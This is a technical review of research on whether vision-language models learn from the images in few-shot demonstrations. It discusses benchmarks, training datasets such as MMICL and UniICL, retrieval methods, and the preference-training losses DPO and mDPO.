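Transcription probably works because it splits the task in two. The model first describes each picture, which is ordinary captioning, and then finds the rule from lines like "3 and 4, answer 12". The second step is a text-only problem, which language models are very good at. In the matched prompts above, transcription would turn the two identical texts into "1 ? 5, result: 6" and "2 ? 3, result: 6", and the text alone would then determine the answer.

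Transcription makes the demonstration images matter indirectly, through the notes the model writes about them. If someone swaps the clocks before the model describes them, the notes change, and the answer should change too.

Relying on words also limits the method. The model has to describe the images before it knows the rule, so it has to guess which features will matter. If it notes that a clock points to 3 and 4 but leaves out the colour of the hands, it can't use those notes to work out a rule about colour. Longer descriptions make such omissions less likely but don't rule them out, and they use more tokens. Some features are also easy to see but hard to describe.

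Jindal, Pal and Chowdhury (2026), in *Instruction Distillation*, measured this last kind of loss. For every labelled training image, they had the model write three short rules in advance: what the object looks like, how it differs from similar classes, and which class people might confuse it with. When a query arrives, an image encoder finds the most similar training images, and the prompt includes either those images or the rules written about them. The rules take about 95 tokens per example and a full-size image about 550. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a budget of roughly 3,300 tokens, the prompt has room for 5 images or 25 sets of rules:

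| What the model classifies | 5 images (%) | 25 sets of written rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 94.7 | 87.5 |
| Textures | 82.7 | 78.2 |
| Aircraft models | 59.2 | 56.3 |
| Pet breeds | 89.7 | 87.7 |
| Satellite images | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Food | 86.2 | 87.4 |
| Scenes | 72.0 | 75.7 |

The written rules did best on scenes and worst on flowers, textures and aircraft, where classes differ in details such as petal shape or fuselage proportions. The comparison favored the rules, since they drew on 25 labeled examples rather than 5.

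At about 1,500 tokens, rules did much better than one full-size image but only slightly better than three smaller ones. On Gemma-3-4B, ten sets of rules averaged 75.9% across the seven datasets, against 56.3% for a single full-size image. When Jindal and colleagues shrank the images so that three fitted into a similar budget, the average for images rose to 74.0%. At the larger budgets, a mixture of images and rules did best on average. With five images and three sets of rules, Gemma reached 80.6%, against 78.2% for five images alone, using about 330 more tokens.

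These results provide little evidence about learning a new rule, because the nearest training images already come with labels that are likely to be correct. They do give a rough estimate of how much is lost when words replace images. Nothing is lost for clocks and printed numbers, but the loss for petals can be seven points.

### Demonstrations that contradict expectations

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, by researchers at Princeton University, instead keeps the images in the prompt. In a familiar failure, a model shown a picture of a three-legged peacock says it has two legs, apparently because it recognises the bird and recalls a fact about birds. The researchers asked whether demonstrations could make the model count the legs in the picture.

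The researchers built a benchmark of five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming an animal's colour, naming a traffic sign's shape, telling which way an object faces, and locating one object relative to another. The main test has 1,160 images, and the expected answer is right for 650 of them. The other 510 are counterfactual, meaning that Google's Gemini image generator changed the one property in question and left the rest alone, as in a diamond-shaped stop sign. The ordinary images also passed through Gemini, so a model couldn't tell the groups apart by their finish. Two annotators labelled each image without knowing the intended answer. The researchers kept an image only if both chose that answer, which left 510 of the 936 counterfactual candidates.

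In most tasks, every demonstration has the same question, so a model can't tell from the question which answer is right. Each possible answer appears about equally often, so there is no majority answer to copy. The demonstrations also mix ordinary and counterfactual images as evenly as possible. A model has to use the images to learn why the answer is 3 for one animal and 4 for the next.

With 16 such demonstrations, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gained 27.2 points on counterfactual images and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion version gained 15.1 and lost 1.6. If the demonstrations had only taught the answer format, scores on both kinds of image should have risen. The 32-billion model started at 86.9% on ordinary images, so it had room to improve there too. Models of 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on counterfactual images. Four other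 model families of around 30 billion parameters also improved overall, by 11.5 to 30.3 points.

I would not lean on the exact sizes.

The published gains for the two groups of images don't average to the overall gain, and the paper reports the 32-billion-parameter model's counterfactual gain on the colour task as 15.3 points in one place and as a rise from 70.0% to 96.7% in another. The pattern is the same in both versions. Results also vary a lot with the choice of demonstrations. On leg counting, the same model averaged 53.7% over ten sets of 16 demonstrations, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points, so someone who writes a single prompt may see far more or far less than the average benefit.

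The facing-direction task is weaker evidence than the other four. Every counterfactual image in it shows an object pointing up or down, and no ordinary image does. Balanced demonstrations make "up" and "down" look like common answers, which alone could raise the counterfactual score.

### Is it the images or the labels?

The same worry applies to the whole study, because a list of answers such as 3, 1, 5, 2 already suggests that these are not normal animals. A model might pick this up from the text, attend more closely to the query image, and never use the demonstration images. As a control, the Princeton researchers replaced every demonstration image with a blank one of the same size and kept the questions and answers. The table gives the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, along with results from two experiments that hide parts of the query image.

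| Task | No demonstrations (%) | 16 demonstrations (%) | 16 with blank images (%) | 16, with the evidence in the query image hidden (%) | No demonstrations, with the object's identity hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg counting | 32.1 | 54.4 | 28.4 | 24.3 | 46.3 |
| Colour | 80.3 | 92.2 | 76.2 | 68.2 | 95.3 |
| Sign shape | 86.4 | 94.5 | 81.5 | 73.8 | 92.6 |

With blank demonstration images, the entire gain disappears on all three tasks, and accuracy falls slightly below the level without demonstrations. The labels therefore don't produce the improvement without the images.

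It is less clear what the model learns from the demonstration images. A blank square labelled "3 legs" might teach it that answers have nothing to do with pictures, which may lower the blank-image score. Shuffling the labels would help clarify this, but the researchers did so only on a simpler version of the tasks, with abstract shapes and no misleading expectations. On those tasks, 32 shuffled demonstrations lowered the 235-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 81.1% to 57.5% but barely changed the 2-billion-parameter model's, from 63.7% to 63.4%. The large model's accuracy therefore clearly depends on whether images and labels match, while the small model's hardly does.

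Another control used demonstrations that count circles among other shapes. Although these contain no animals, they raised leg-counting accuracy from 32.1% to 43.5%, about half of the full gain. Demonstrations about the colours of animals raised it only to 34.6%, and demonstrations about traffic signs lowered it to 25.2%. This suggests that a good part of what the model picks up is the instruction to count what is in the picture, which it can learn from demonstrations without animals.

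The masking experiments masked only query-image tokens. The researchers used probes to translate the model's internal image tokens into approximate words, then stopped the answer from attending to those that translated to the animal or sign, such as "peacock". Without any demonstrations, this improved leg counting by 14 points and colour naming by 15. Hiding the same number of random tokens lowered leg counting by 4 points and raised colour naming by 3.5. Hiding the tokens for the visible evidence, such as the legs, undid the benefit of 16 demonstrations. The researchers also found that demonstrations shifted attention from the animal or sign tokens to the visible-evidence tokens, but they measured attention only within the query image.

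Together, these results suggest a fairly specific account. The model can already answer in two ways, by recalling what is typical or by looking, and the demonstrations change the odds between them. The paper writes this as a sum over ways of answering, s:

p(answer | query, demonstrations) = Σₛ p(answer | query, s) · p(s | query, demonstrations).

The demonstrations affect the second factor but don't improve the first, which is how well the model performs once it has chosen a method. In a further test, the pictures showed 8 to 16 plain shapes, so counting was hard and there was nothing misleading to recall. Demonstrations helped for some numbers of shapes and hurt for others, which is consistent with this explanation.

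In Pan and colleagues' terms, this is closer to task recognition than to task learning, although the recognition unusually depends on the demonstration images. The model reads the query image better but does not learn a new rule like the one in the clock puzzle. This is still one of the clearer cases of a prompt that makes demonstration images matter, at least for large models. However, the same demonstrations lowered both large models' scores on counting the legs of ordinary animals by 6 to 7 points.

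### Choosing demonstrations by similarity

The more common approach is to retrieve demonstrations that resemble the query. RICES (retrieval-based in-context example selection) chooses them by image similarity. MMICES (Chen et al., 2023) first collects a pool of examples with similar images, then keeps those whose text is most similar to the query's text.

The second step helps because RICES, given a question about which shop sells a pizza, may return other pizzas with questions about their type or shape. On GQA, OpenFlamingo-9B scored 36.3% with four random demonstrations, 36.9% with RICES and 40.7% with MMICES. Text similarity alone was unreliable, because a question like "What is in this picture?" fits almost any image, and on VQAv2 it did worse than choosing demonstrations at random.

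But both methods use the images mainly to find demonstrations, and the accompanying text is what helps. MMICES goes further by choosing more relevant text. This may be a good way to raise accuracy on these older models, but it does nothing new to make them use the demonstration images.

Qin and colleagues compared searching for demonstrations by text, by image and by both on six models, and searching by both had the best average on every model. Retrieved demonstrations beat random ones by only 3.84% on average, and this figure is hard to interpret because the averages mix accuracy with caption scores and measures of word overlap.

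Xu and colleagues suggest corrupting the images and the text to see which the model relies on more for a given task, then choosing demonstrations by similarity in that one. Text similarity worked well on most of their tasks. Image similarity helped greatly with extracting fields from text-heavy pictures, the task where corrupting the images also did the most damage. That result depends on the 8-billion-parameter IDEFICS2, which solved only about 30 of the 200 extraction problems, because the 80-billion-parameter model solved at most 3. A demonstration with a similar-looking receipt also contains similar fields as text, so the benefit may not come from the image. Removing the images after the search, as Chen and colleagues did with RICES, would help show how much of the benefit comes from them.

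Xu and colleagues' tests with unanswerable questions and reversed yes/no answers show how easily models copy answers from demonstrations chosen by text similarity. A demonstration that asks nearly the same question as the query gives the model an answer to copy, whatever the image shows. On the unanswerable questions, IDEFICS2 admitted uncertainty in 0.6% of cases without demonstrations, 37.4% with random ones and 63.2% with the best text-based search. When the yes/no answers in the demonstrations were reversed, the models did not adopt the reversal from random or image-matched demonstrations. With text-matched demonstrations, all the smaller models adopted it, and only GPT-4o kept giving factual answers.

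This is almost the opposite of the Princeton design. A search for similar examples tends to gather demonstrations that share the query's answer, so copying an answer often works. Balanced demonstrations spread the answers evenly, so with five possible answers, copying one at random is right only 20% of the time. A search method meant to make models rely more on the images would probably look for examples with the same question, similar pictures and different answers.

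### Demonstrations with written reasoning

A demonstration normally gives only the final answer, which may be too little to learn from. Huang and colleagues worked with models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. For these models, the usual prompt is also inconsistent, because the demonstrations show only answers while the model has to produce both reasoning and an answer. Huang and colleagues therefore had the model first write its own step-by-step reasoning for every demonstration, then included that reasoning in the prompt in the same format the model uses for the query.

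Matching the format helped, sometimes a lot. On M3CoT, a set of multi-step questions with images, LLaVA-CoT scored 42.3% with eight ordinary demonstrations and 51.0% with eight that included reasoning. It scored 56.3% with no demonstrations, so the better format recovered only part of the accuracy lost by adding them. For most of the models and datasets, the best score with one, two, four or eight demonstrations was no higher than the score with none, and where it was higher, the margin was usually small.

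To test whether bad reasoning in the demonstrations was to blame, Huang and colleagues removed examples that the model had answered wrongly and supplied correct explanations. For VL-Rethinker-7B, one of the stronger reasoning models, neither change moved any score by more than 1.5 points. They conclude that current models make little use of the content of demonstrations. That seems right for these datasets, but their questions can be fully understood without demonstrations, so there was no hidden rule to find. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the same models would learn from demonstration images when they had to.

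Written reasoning could even make the images less important. In the clock puzzle, a line of reasoning such as "The hands point to 3 and 4, and 3 × 4 = 12" gives the whole rule in text. A model that writes this line itself has to read the clock, as in transcription, but if a person wrote it, the model can solve the query without looking at any of the demonstration clocks.

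## Does training on interleaved pages and few-shot instructions teach models to use the images?

Prompting can only draw on what a model learned in training. The first attempts to change what models learn used training data that looked like few-shot prompts. Researchers trained models on whole web pages, known as interleaved data, because the pages alternate images and text. Others fine-tuned models on instructions preceded by worked examples, which is called in-context instruction tuning. Both kinds of training tend to raise few-shot scores, but most of these datasets do little to encourage a model to use the demonstration images.

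### Web pages and Flamingo's mask

Flamingo (2022) and OpenFlamingo (2023) learned partly from web pages with the images left in place. The model predicts the text of the page one token at a time, so its loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | earlier text, earlier images).

An image far up the page lowers this loss only if it helps predict text that the words and the nearest image leave uncertain, which is probably rare. For example, a recipe page may show chopped onions and then the finished stew, but the caption under the stew hardly depends on the photograph of the onions. In *MMICL*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2023) similarly criticize web data because the text often doesn't refer to particular images, and images far apart on a page may have little to do with each other.

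Flamingo's masked cross-attention adds a second obstacle because it lets text attend only to the nearest image before it. This links each piece of text to its own image, which is a sensible default for captions. In the clock puzzle, however, the tokens of the first answer, 12, can attend to the first clock, while the tokens of the final question can attend only to the query clock. To learn the rule, the model has to store "3 and 4" in the hidden states of the first demonstration's text, then retrieve it through ordinary self-attention when processing the final question.

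This is possible, but the model has to select what to store before it processes the query. Transcribing images in advance has the same weakness, but here the stored information also has to fit into the hidden states of a few words. A model without the mask can attend directly to the image of the clock while it processes the query.

### What interleaved training changed

To see what interleaved data adds, dos Santos and colleagues compared seven models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on three captioning benchmarks (COCO, Flickr30K and NoCaps). OpenFlamingo-9B, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, and Idefics2 before and after its instruction tuning were trained on interleaved data. LLaVA v1.5 and two versions of InstructBLIP were trained on single images paired with text. The demonstrations were the COCO training images most similar to the query image, with their captions.

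More demonstrations generally helped the interleaved models, although LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave only held steady, and they hurt the models trained on pairs. The score of LLaVA v1.5 fell to zero from eight demonstrations onward. This may be because the input was too long, since LLaVA v1.5 uses 576 tokens per image, so nine images take 5,184 tokens, and its language model was built for 4,096.

The models compared also differ in the amount of training data, as well as the type. According to the paper's figures, OpenFlamingo trained on about 2.1 billion examples and Idefics2 on 351 million, compared with 15 million for InstructBLIP and 0.15 million for LLaVA v1.5. The underlying language model also seems to matter. The InstructBLIP version built on Flan-T5, whose text-only training included few-shot prompts, levelled off at eight demonstrations, while the Vicuna version kept getting worse.

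Most models did about as well when the researchers blacked out the demonstration images and kept the captions, so the images were not the main source of the better few-shot scores. The demonstrations came from a search for images similar to the query image, so their captions often partly describe it. Interleaved training seems to have taught the models to use such captions.

Instruction tuning then weakened even that limited use of demonstrations. The tuned version of Idefics2 captioned much better than the untuned one without demonstrations, but with many demonstrations it scored about 20 points lower on CIDEr-D, a variant of the CIDEr score. With five demonstrations in the prompt, the untuned model spread attention over their captions in its middle and final layers, while the tuned model gave little attention to the middle of the prompt after its first layer.

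This comparison is the cleaner of the two because it follows one model through one stage of training, but it covers only that model. CIDEr-D also rewards wording close to the human captions, so a tuned model that has its own captioning style and stops borrowing from the demonstrations would score lower even if it recognized the image content just as well. The result shows that the tuned model relies less on demonstrations, which in this case were useful mainly for their text.

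### How MMICL builds its training data

MMICL was the most elaborate early attempt to fix the training data. Zhao and colleagues started from BLIP-2 or InstructBLIP, which were built to take one image at a time. A module called the Q-Former condenses each image into 32 tokens, a projection layer converts them to the language model's format, and the language model processes them in sequence with the words. MMICL has no Flamingo-style mask, so the text of the final question can attend to every image.

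The training data, the MIC dataset, has three features. The first is an image declaration, a label for every image. The prompt introduces each image with words like "image 0 is", then a marker reserved for that image, then its visual tokens, so later text can refer to "image 0" without ambiguity.

The second ingredient is sets of linked images. Some are eight frames from the same video. Others come from VCR, a dataset of questions about scenes with boxes already marking the people and objects. An automatic pipeline crops each boxed region and puts the crop into the question in place of the words for that person or object. A question about why one person is quarrelling with another then contains a picture of each person, and the model has to relate the two.

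The in-context examples are the third. For most of the datasets, the pipeline samples a few other items from the same dataset and places them before the item to be answered. A training example then has the form

(P₁, …, P_N, X, q, a), with Pⱼ = (Xⱼ, qⱼ, aⱼ),

where X is the declared image or images, q the question with its instruction, and a the answer. ChatGPT helped write varied instructions, ten templates per dataset, and a training example contains at most eight images.

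The full dataset has 5.8 million examples drawn from 16 existing datasets. The researchers trained on only about 10% of it because they lacked the computing power to use more. They sampled each dataset in proportion to the square root of its size. As a result, GQA appears only about ten times as often as OK-VQA, though it has 105 times as many training items.

Training has two stages. In the first, the Q-Former and the projection layer learn to produce visual tokens that a frozen language model can read. The researchers skipped this stage because the BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP checkpoints had already completed it. In the second stage, they used MIC to train the projection layer and the weights that produce the query and value vectors in the language model's attention, and froze everything else. Training the largest version took about two days on six GPUs.

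Very little of this data requires the demonstration images. The sources are mostly captioning and question-answering sets such as COCO, VQAv2, GQA and TextVQA, and the templates state the task. One captioning template tells the model to describe the objects, people and scenery in the image, which it can do from the query image alone. Even the image classification items use ordinary object names. The linked images matter because they are part of the question. They teach the model to read several images at once, which it must be able to do before it can learn from demonstration images, but the two skills are different.

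### What MMICL's results show

The table gives scores for the four versions of MMICL with zero and four demonstrations. The training data included VQAv2 and Flickr30K but not VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people.

| Language model and starting point | VQAv2, 0 → 4 shots | Flickr30K captions, 0 → 4 shots | VizWiz, 0 → 4 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL, BLIP-2 | 62.2 → 62.6 | 83.5 → 83.8 | 25.0 → 50.2 |
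| FLAN-T5-XXL, BLIP-2 | 70.0 → 69.8 | 85.0 → 89.3 | 29.3 → 33.2 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, InstructBLIP | 69.1 → 69.2 | 82.7 → 88.3 | 29.9 → 33.2 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL, InstructBLIP | 70.3 → 70.6 | 74.0 → 88.8 | 24.5 → 50.3 |

The demonstrations barely change the scores on VQAv2. Zhao and colleagues write that examples lowered the Flickr30K scores, but their own figures show a rise for every version. The two gains of about 25 points on VizWiz are the paper's main evidence that MMICL can adapt to a new task from a few examples.

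VizWiz is a poor test of whether models use demonstration images, because its demonstrations partly teach the expected wording, as Zong and colleagues later found. Zhao and colleagues themselves attribute InstructBLIP's odd VizWiz scores to correct answers that failed exact-match scoring. Four examples of the right phrasing could fix that without any demonstration images.

The ablations support the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues retrained one version of the model without parts of the training recipe, kept the amount of data the same, and measured how much five demonstrations helped.

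| Training data | VizWiz, 0 → 5 shots | Gain on VizWiz | Gain on Flickr30K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 27.1 → 42.7 | 15.6 | 4.2 |
| Without linked images | 23.4 → 37.1 | 13.7 | 0.2 |
| Without in-context examples | 15.9 → 28.3 | 12.4 | 0.6 |
| Plain instructions only | 28.1 → 36.2 | 8.1 | 1.5 |

The version trained without in-context examples during this stage still gained 12.4 points on VizWiz from demonstrations, compared with 15.6 for the full recipe, so most of the full recipe's gain did not come from practice with few-shot prompts. These ablations all change the training data, and none removes or swaps the demonstration images at test time, so they don't show how much of any gain depended on those images.

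There is much better evidence that MMICL uses the images in the question. Winoground gives a model two pictures and two captions made of the same words in a different order, and its strictest score counts an item only if every match is right. The full recipe scored 38.8, while the version without image declarations scored 3.0. On NLVR2, where the model judges whether a statement about two pictures is true, leaving out the linked images lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 59.6%.

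The researchers also split the illustrated questions in ScienceQA, a school science benchmark, into 1,012 that need the picture and 1,005 that don't. InstructBLIP scored 60.7% on the questions that need the picture and 82.0% on the others, while MMICL scored 81.7% and 82.6%. The researchers credit MMICL with curing language bias. That may be right, but the test includes no demonstrations, so it measures only how well the models use the query image.

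One result is relevant to demonstration images, although the paper gives it little attention. In Bongard-HOI, the prompt contains pictures that show some action and pictures that don't, and the model has to decide which group a final picture belongs to. The two groups differ only in the action. For example, one shows people riding a bicycle and the other shows people holding one. If the prompt doesn't name the action, a model that ignores the earlier pictures should score about 50%.

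The second stage of training raised accuracy on 2,000 such items in all four versions, by 3.9 to 21.1 points, and the best version reached 74.2%. These gains are hard to explain by copied phrasing, though a test with the earlier pictures blanked or swapped would have settled whether the models used them. The result suggests training on linked images and few-shot prompts can improve the use of earlier pictures to some degree, even though most of the examples don't require it.

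### Otter and multi-image conversations

Otter (2023) applied in-context instruction tuning to OpenFlamingo, using MIMIC-IT, a dataset that places related examples before each instruction. It kept a Flamingo-style design, so it inherited the problem with the mask. Zhao and colleagues criticise the dataset for lacking both closely related images and explicit references to particular images. Most of its instructions also state the task, and the model doesn't need the preceding examples when the instruction and query image determine the answer.

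In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Otter scored 47.2% on NLVR2, which uses pairs of images and where guessing gives about 50%. On the ScienceQA split, it scored 55.7% when the picture was necessary and 70.9% when it wasn't. Zhao and colleagues built a competing model, and they tested Otter without demonstrations. Still, the results suggest that Otter had trouble relating even two images, so it probably couldn't have learned a rule from four.

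Doveh and colleagues (2024) turned existing instruction data into conversations about several images, with one task shared by all the turns. This is closer to a real few-shot prompt, because each turn is an example of the same task. But the model needs the earlier turns only if the last question leaves part of the task unstated. If the question in every turn is "What colour is the largest object?", the model can ignore everything before the last turn. If the question is only "What is the answer?", the model has to infer from the earlier images and answers that the task is to name the colour of the largest object.

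### What the data would have to look like

Real datasets differ in too many ways at once to show which property matters. The small synthetic networks of *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* are useful here. Huang and colleagues had them read eight labelled examples and then an unlabelled query. Each example consists of an item from a first modality, a matching item from a second, and a label. An item is a noisy copy of its class's central vector μₖ,

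x = (μₖ + εη) / √(1 + ε²),

where η is random noise and ε sets how much members of a class vary. The tests used either new classes or familiar classes with permuted labels, so a network could not succeed by remembering which label a class had in training.

The networks relied more on their context when the data had many classes with a lot of variation within each. Putting several examples of the same class in one prompt had the same effect, probably because searching the prompt was then more likely to succeed.

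The order of training mattered a great deal with two modalities. A network first trained on one modality with 8,192 classes, and the second modality was then added through a small projector. The network needed only 256 classes in the second modality to learn well from context.

The reason is that the networks find their answers with two attention heads, both of which form in the first stage of training. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about each item onto the position of the label that follows it. An induction head in the second layer then compares the query with those copies and retrieves the label of the best match. During the second stage of training, the previous-token head hardly changed, while the induction head grew stronger as accuracy rose. Disabling the previous-token head lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 19.9%, and disabling the induction head lowered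 it to 6.2%.

So the network could already look up a label in its prompt. It only had to learn from the second modality which items match. This is also why features that line up badly with the first modality hurt performance, and why a good encoder helped.

When Huang and colleagues trained both modalities together from the start, the asymmetry reversed. The number of classes in the second modality mattered more, apparently because the item from that modality came directly before the label and was the easiest thing to copy. Text dominates in today's models partly because they learn language first.

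The networks used the second modality, since replacing all of its items with zeros lowered accuracy from 96.7% to 33.6%. But this replaced the items in the query as well as those in the demonstrations, so the drop doesn't measure how much the demonstrations' items contributed.

The researchers then looked for the same heads in a real model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on Fast Open MiniImageNet, the task with two invented names. Most of the relevant heads also ranked highly in the text-only model it was built from. Disabling the five strongest induction heads lowered accuracy from 74% to 58%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. That test had only 50 queries, so each figure has a standard error of 6 or 7 points.

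They also fine-tuned the model on 100 examples of this task, and its accuracy rose. Before, during and after training, it always answered with one of the names in the prompt, so the gain can't come from learning the answer format. The text doesn't show which name fits the query image, so the model must have improved by comparing that image with the demonstration images. The evaluation set had only 16 items, so the size of the gain means little, but the reasoning is sound. It also explains why training on captions and ordinary questions teaches models so little about using demonstration images. A dog is called "dog" in every training example, so the model can store the connection in its weights and doesn't need to find it in the prompt.

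### UniICL

Two datasets from 2026 include some tasks that do require looking things up. In *UniICL*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 766,868 training examples, each with eight demonstrations, for models that both read and generate images. They sort the tasks into six levels by what the demonstrations contribute. The table gives the size of each level's training pool after duplicates were removed, and a judgement, based on the task descriptions, of whether the demonstration images are necessary. The scores are for the tasks with text answers, first without demonstrations and then with the number of demonstrations that worked best. BAGEL is the model they started from.

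| Level | Training pool | Demonstration images necessary? | BAGEL | UniICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, such as naming an attribute | 190,100 | Mostly not | 72.7 → 72.7 | 66.9 → 80.9 |
| Imitation, such as captions in a certain style | 194,289 | Mostly not, as the text shows the style | 69.3 → 72.8 | 60.8 → 76.6 |
| Conception, new names for new visual concepts | 100,000 | Yes | 23.0 → 41.0 | 20.0 → 70.0 |
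| Deduction, such as planning a next step | 29,824 | Unclear | 60.0 (one setting) | 88.0 (one setting) |
| Analogy, applying an unstated rule | 69,738 | Probably | 40.6 → 68.6 | 37.0 → 85.4 |
| Discernment, such as spotting forgeries | 149,138 | Mostly not, as the text gives criteria | 51.6 → 66.4 | 83.1 → 87.3 |

Demonstrations help the trained model most on conception and analogy tasks, which make up a little under a quarter of the pool. On conception tasks, the benefit grew from 18 points to 50. Learning to use the images would produce such an increase, though better visual perception could account for some of it.

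Training had two stages of 10,000 steps. The first covered tasks with text answers, and the second mainly covered image generation. The researchers also added a module, CAPM, that summarises each demonstration in a few vectors and uses them to scale the output of the attention layers. It separates the question from the answer, rather than the image from the text. Most of the gain in peak scores on text-answer tasks came from the training data, not the module. The average was 59.3 for BAGEL, 77.0 after training without the module, and 78.9 with it.

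Results on VL-ICL Bench, which UniICL's makers did not design, are less even:

| Task | BAGEL, 0 shots → best | UniICL, 0 shots → best |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Open MiniImageNet | 0.0 → 72.0 | 0.0 → 83.5 |
| Operator Induction | 0.0 → 25.0 | 38.3 → 81.7 |
| Interleaved Operator Induction | 38.3 → 65.0 | 30.0 → 55.0 |
| Fast Matching MiniImageNet | 0.0 → 56.2 | 0.0 → 57.2 |

The trained model scored 83.5% on invented names, well above what repeating a name at random would give, so it improved at something other than copying. On operator induction, the benefit of demonstrations grew from 25 points to 43. But the model did worse when each number had its own picture, and it stayed near guessing level at matching pairs of pictures. Whatever it learned about demonstration images doesn't yet extend to comparing several of them.

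Xu and colleagues also tested stability by replacing demonstrations with random ones, reversing their order, or mixing in mismatched ones. With random replacements, scores on text-answer tasks changed by an average of 7.1% for BAGEL and 2.1% for UniICL. They count the smaller change as a success, which it is for someone who wants dependable answers. But it also suggests that UniICL depends less on its demonstrations, because a model that relies on them should do worse when they are bad. The replacements may still have shown the right task, in which case the small change is weak evidence either way. These tests also change whole demonstrations, including the text, so they can't isolate the effect of the images.

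### ActICL

*ActICL* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to choose its own demonstrations. The model can search a bank of examples, read the promising ones in full, add them to its prompt or drop them, and then answer. Most of the 20,000 training items are questions about documents, charts, diagrams and photographs, which the model can usually answer from the query image alone. Some items use handwritten characters, textures and birds with randomly assigned labels, so the model can only learn what a label means from the demonstration images.

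The model first imitates its own successful attempts, about 4,000 of them, and then learns by reinforcement. The reward for a set of demonstrations S is

R = r̄ − λ₁ · (tokens in S / limit) − λ₂ · (tokens spent on the search / limit),

where r̄ is the average score of several answers given with S in the prompt. An attempt that fails to produce a valid set gets a fixed penalty. A separate term rewards the better answers among those given with the same demonstrations.

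This reward could also teach the model when demonstration images matter, if the training set has enough items with random labels. Images take up many tokens, so the reward penalizes each demonstration image the model keeps. When the model can answer from the query image alone, it does best to keep few demonstration images or choose small ones. On the items with random labels, dropping the images loses far more reward than avoiding the penalty gains.

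With four demonstrations, the trained Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.2% on VL-ICL Bench. The untrained model scored 69.5% with demonstrations found by MMICES and 29.3% with none. Better demonstrations and a model that is better at using them both contribute to that improvement, and Li and colleagues ran two further experiments that help separate the two effects.

In one study, the trained model only chose demonstrations, and other models answered. GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 3.5 points higher on three visual benchmarks with these demonstrations than with those chosen by MMICES. GPT-5.6-Sol had not been retrained, so it used images the same way as before. The gain came from more helpful demonstrations, possibly because of their text.

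In the other, MMICES chose the demonstrations for every model, and the researchers compared models trained in different ways. On MME-Reasoning with four demonstrations, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 27.8% without further training, 29.5% after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on data from the same sources, and 34.4% after ActICL training. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of stronger reasoning over contexts that mix images and text. But training on hard visual questions may just have made the model better at answering the query. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations because every model saw the same intact demonstrations. Shuffling the demonstration images for both the trained and untrained models would distinguish them.

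## Does replacing the answers with meaningless symbols make models read the images?

A model could answer most few-shot training examples without any demonstrations. Replacing the answers with meaningless words prevents this. If one demonstration labels a narrow street "rhondda" and another labels a wide street "odwyer", nothing in the text shows which word fits a new picture, so the model has to compare that picture with the earlier ones. *SymDPO* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) combined such labels with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

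### Learning from pairs of answers

Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of a correct answer. Preference training adds a worse answer and teaches the model to rank the two. The older way of doing this, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and the scores should predict which answer people choose:

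p(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here y_w is the chosen answer and y_l is the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its answers score higher. A penalty of strength β limits how far the model moves from the reference model, a frozen copy of itself.

As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the separate reward model is unnecessary. For any given reward, the best language model under this penalty has a known form,

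π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

L = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]).

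Suppose "rhondda" is the chosen answer, "odwyer" is the rejected one, and β is 0.1.

| | Probability of "rhondda" | Probability of "odwyer" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.693 |
| After training, case 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.626 |
| After training, case 2 | 0.10 | 0.0375 | 0.626 |

Before training, the model is identical to its reference, so the difference inside σ is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. In case 1, "rhondda" has become twice as likely and "odwyer" half as likely. The difference is 0.1 × (log 2 − log ½) = 0.139, σ(0.139) is 0.535, and the loss is 0.626.

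Case 2 has the same loss even though the chosen answer has become less likely. DPO only compares how the two probabilities have changed, and "odwyer" has fallen further than "rhondda".

### A preference that doesn't need the image

In a vision-language model, the prompt x includes the image, but the loss doesn't require the ranking to depend on it. If the rejected answers are implausible given the question alone, the model can learn to rank them lower without using the image.

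Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MDPO* with Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model. They trained it with ordinary DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. They then used MMHalBench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 0 to 6, to check whether the model invented things that were not in the picture. The version trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better. Training with images had raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28.

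Their remedy, mDPO, adds a second comparison in which only the image changes. The question q and the chosen answer stay the same, and the model has to find that answer more likely with the original image m_w than with a cropped version m_l:

L_image = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | m_w, q)/π_ref(y_w | m_w, q)] − β log[π(y_w | m_l, q)/π_ref(y_w | m_l, q)]).

A model that ignores the image gives the answer the same probability with or without the full image. It cannot get this loss below log 2 if the reference model assigns the answer at least as high a probability with the full image as without it. Another term addresses the problem in case 2 by pushing the chosen answer's probability above its starting value.

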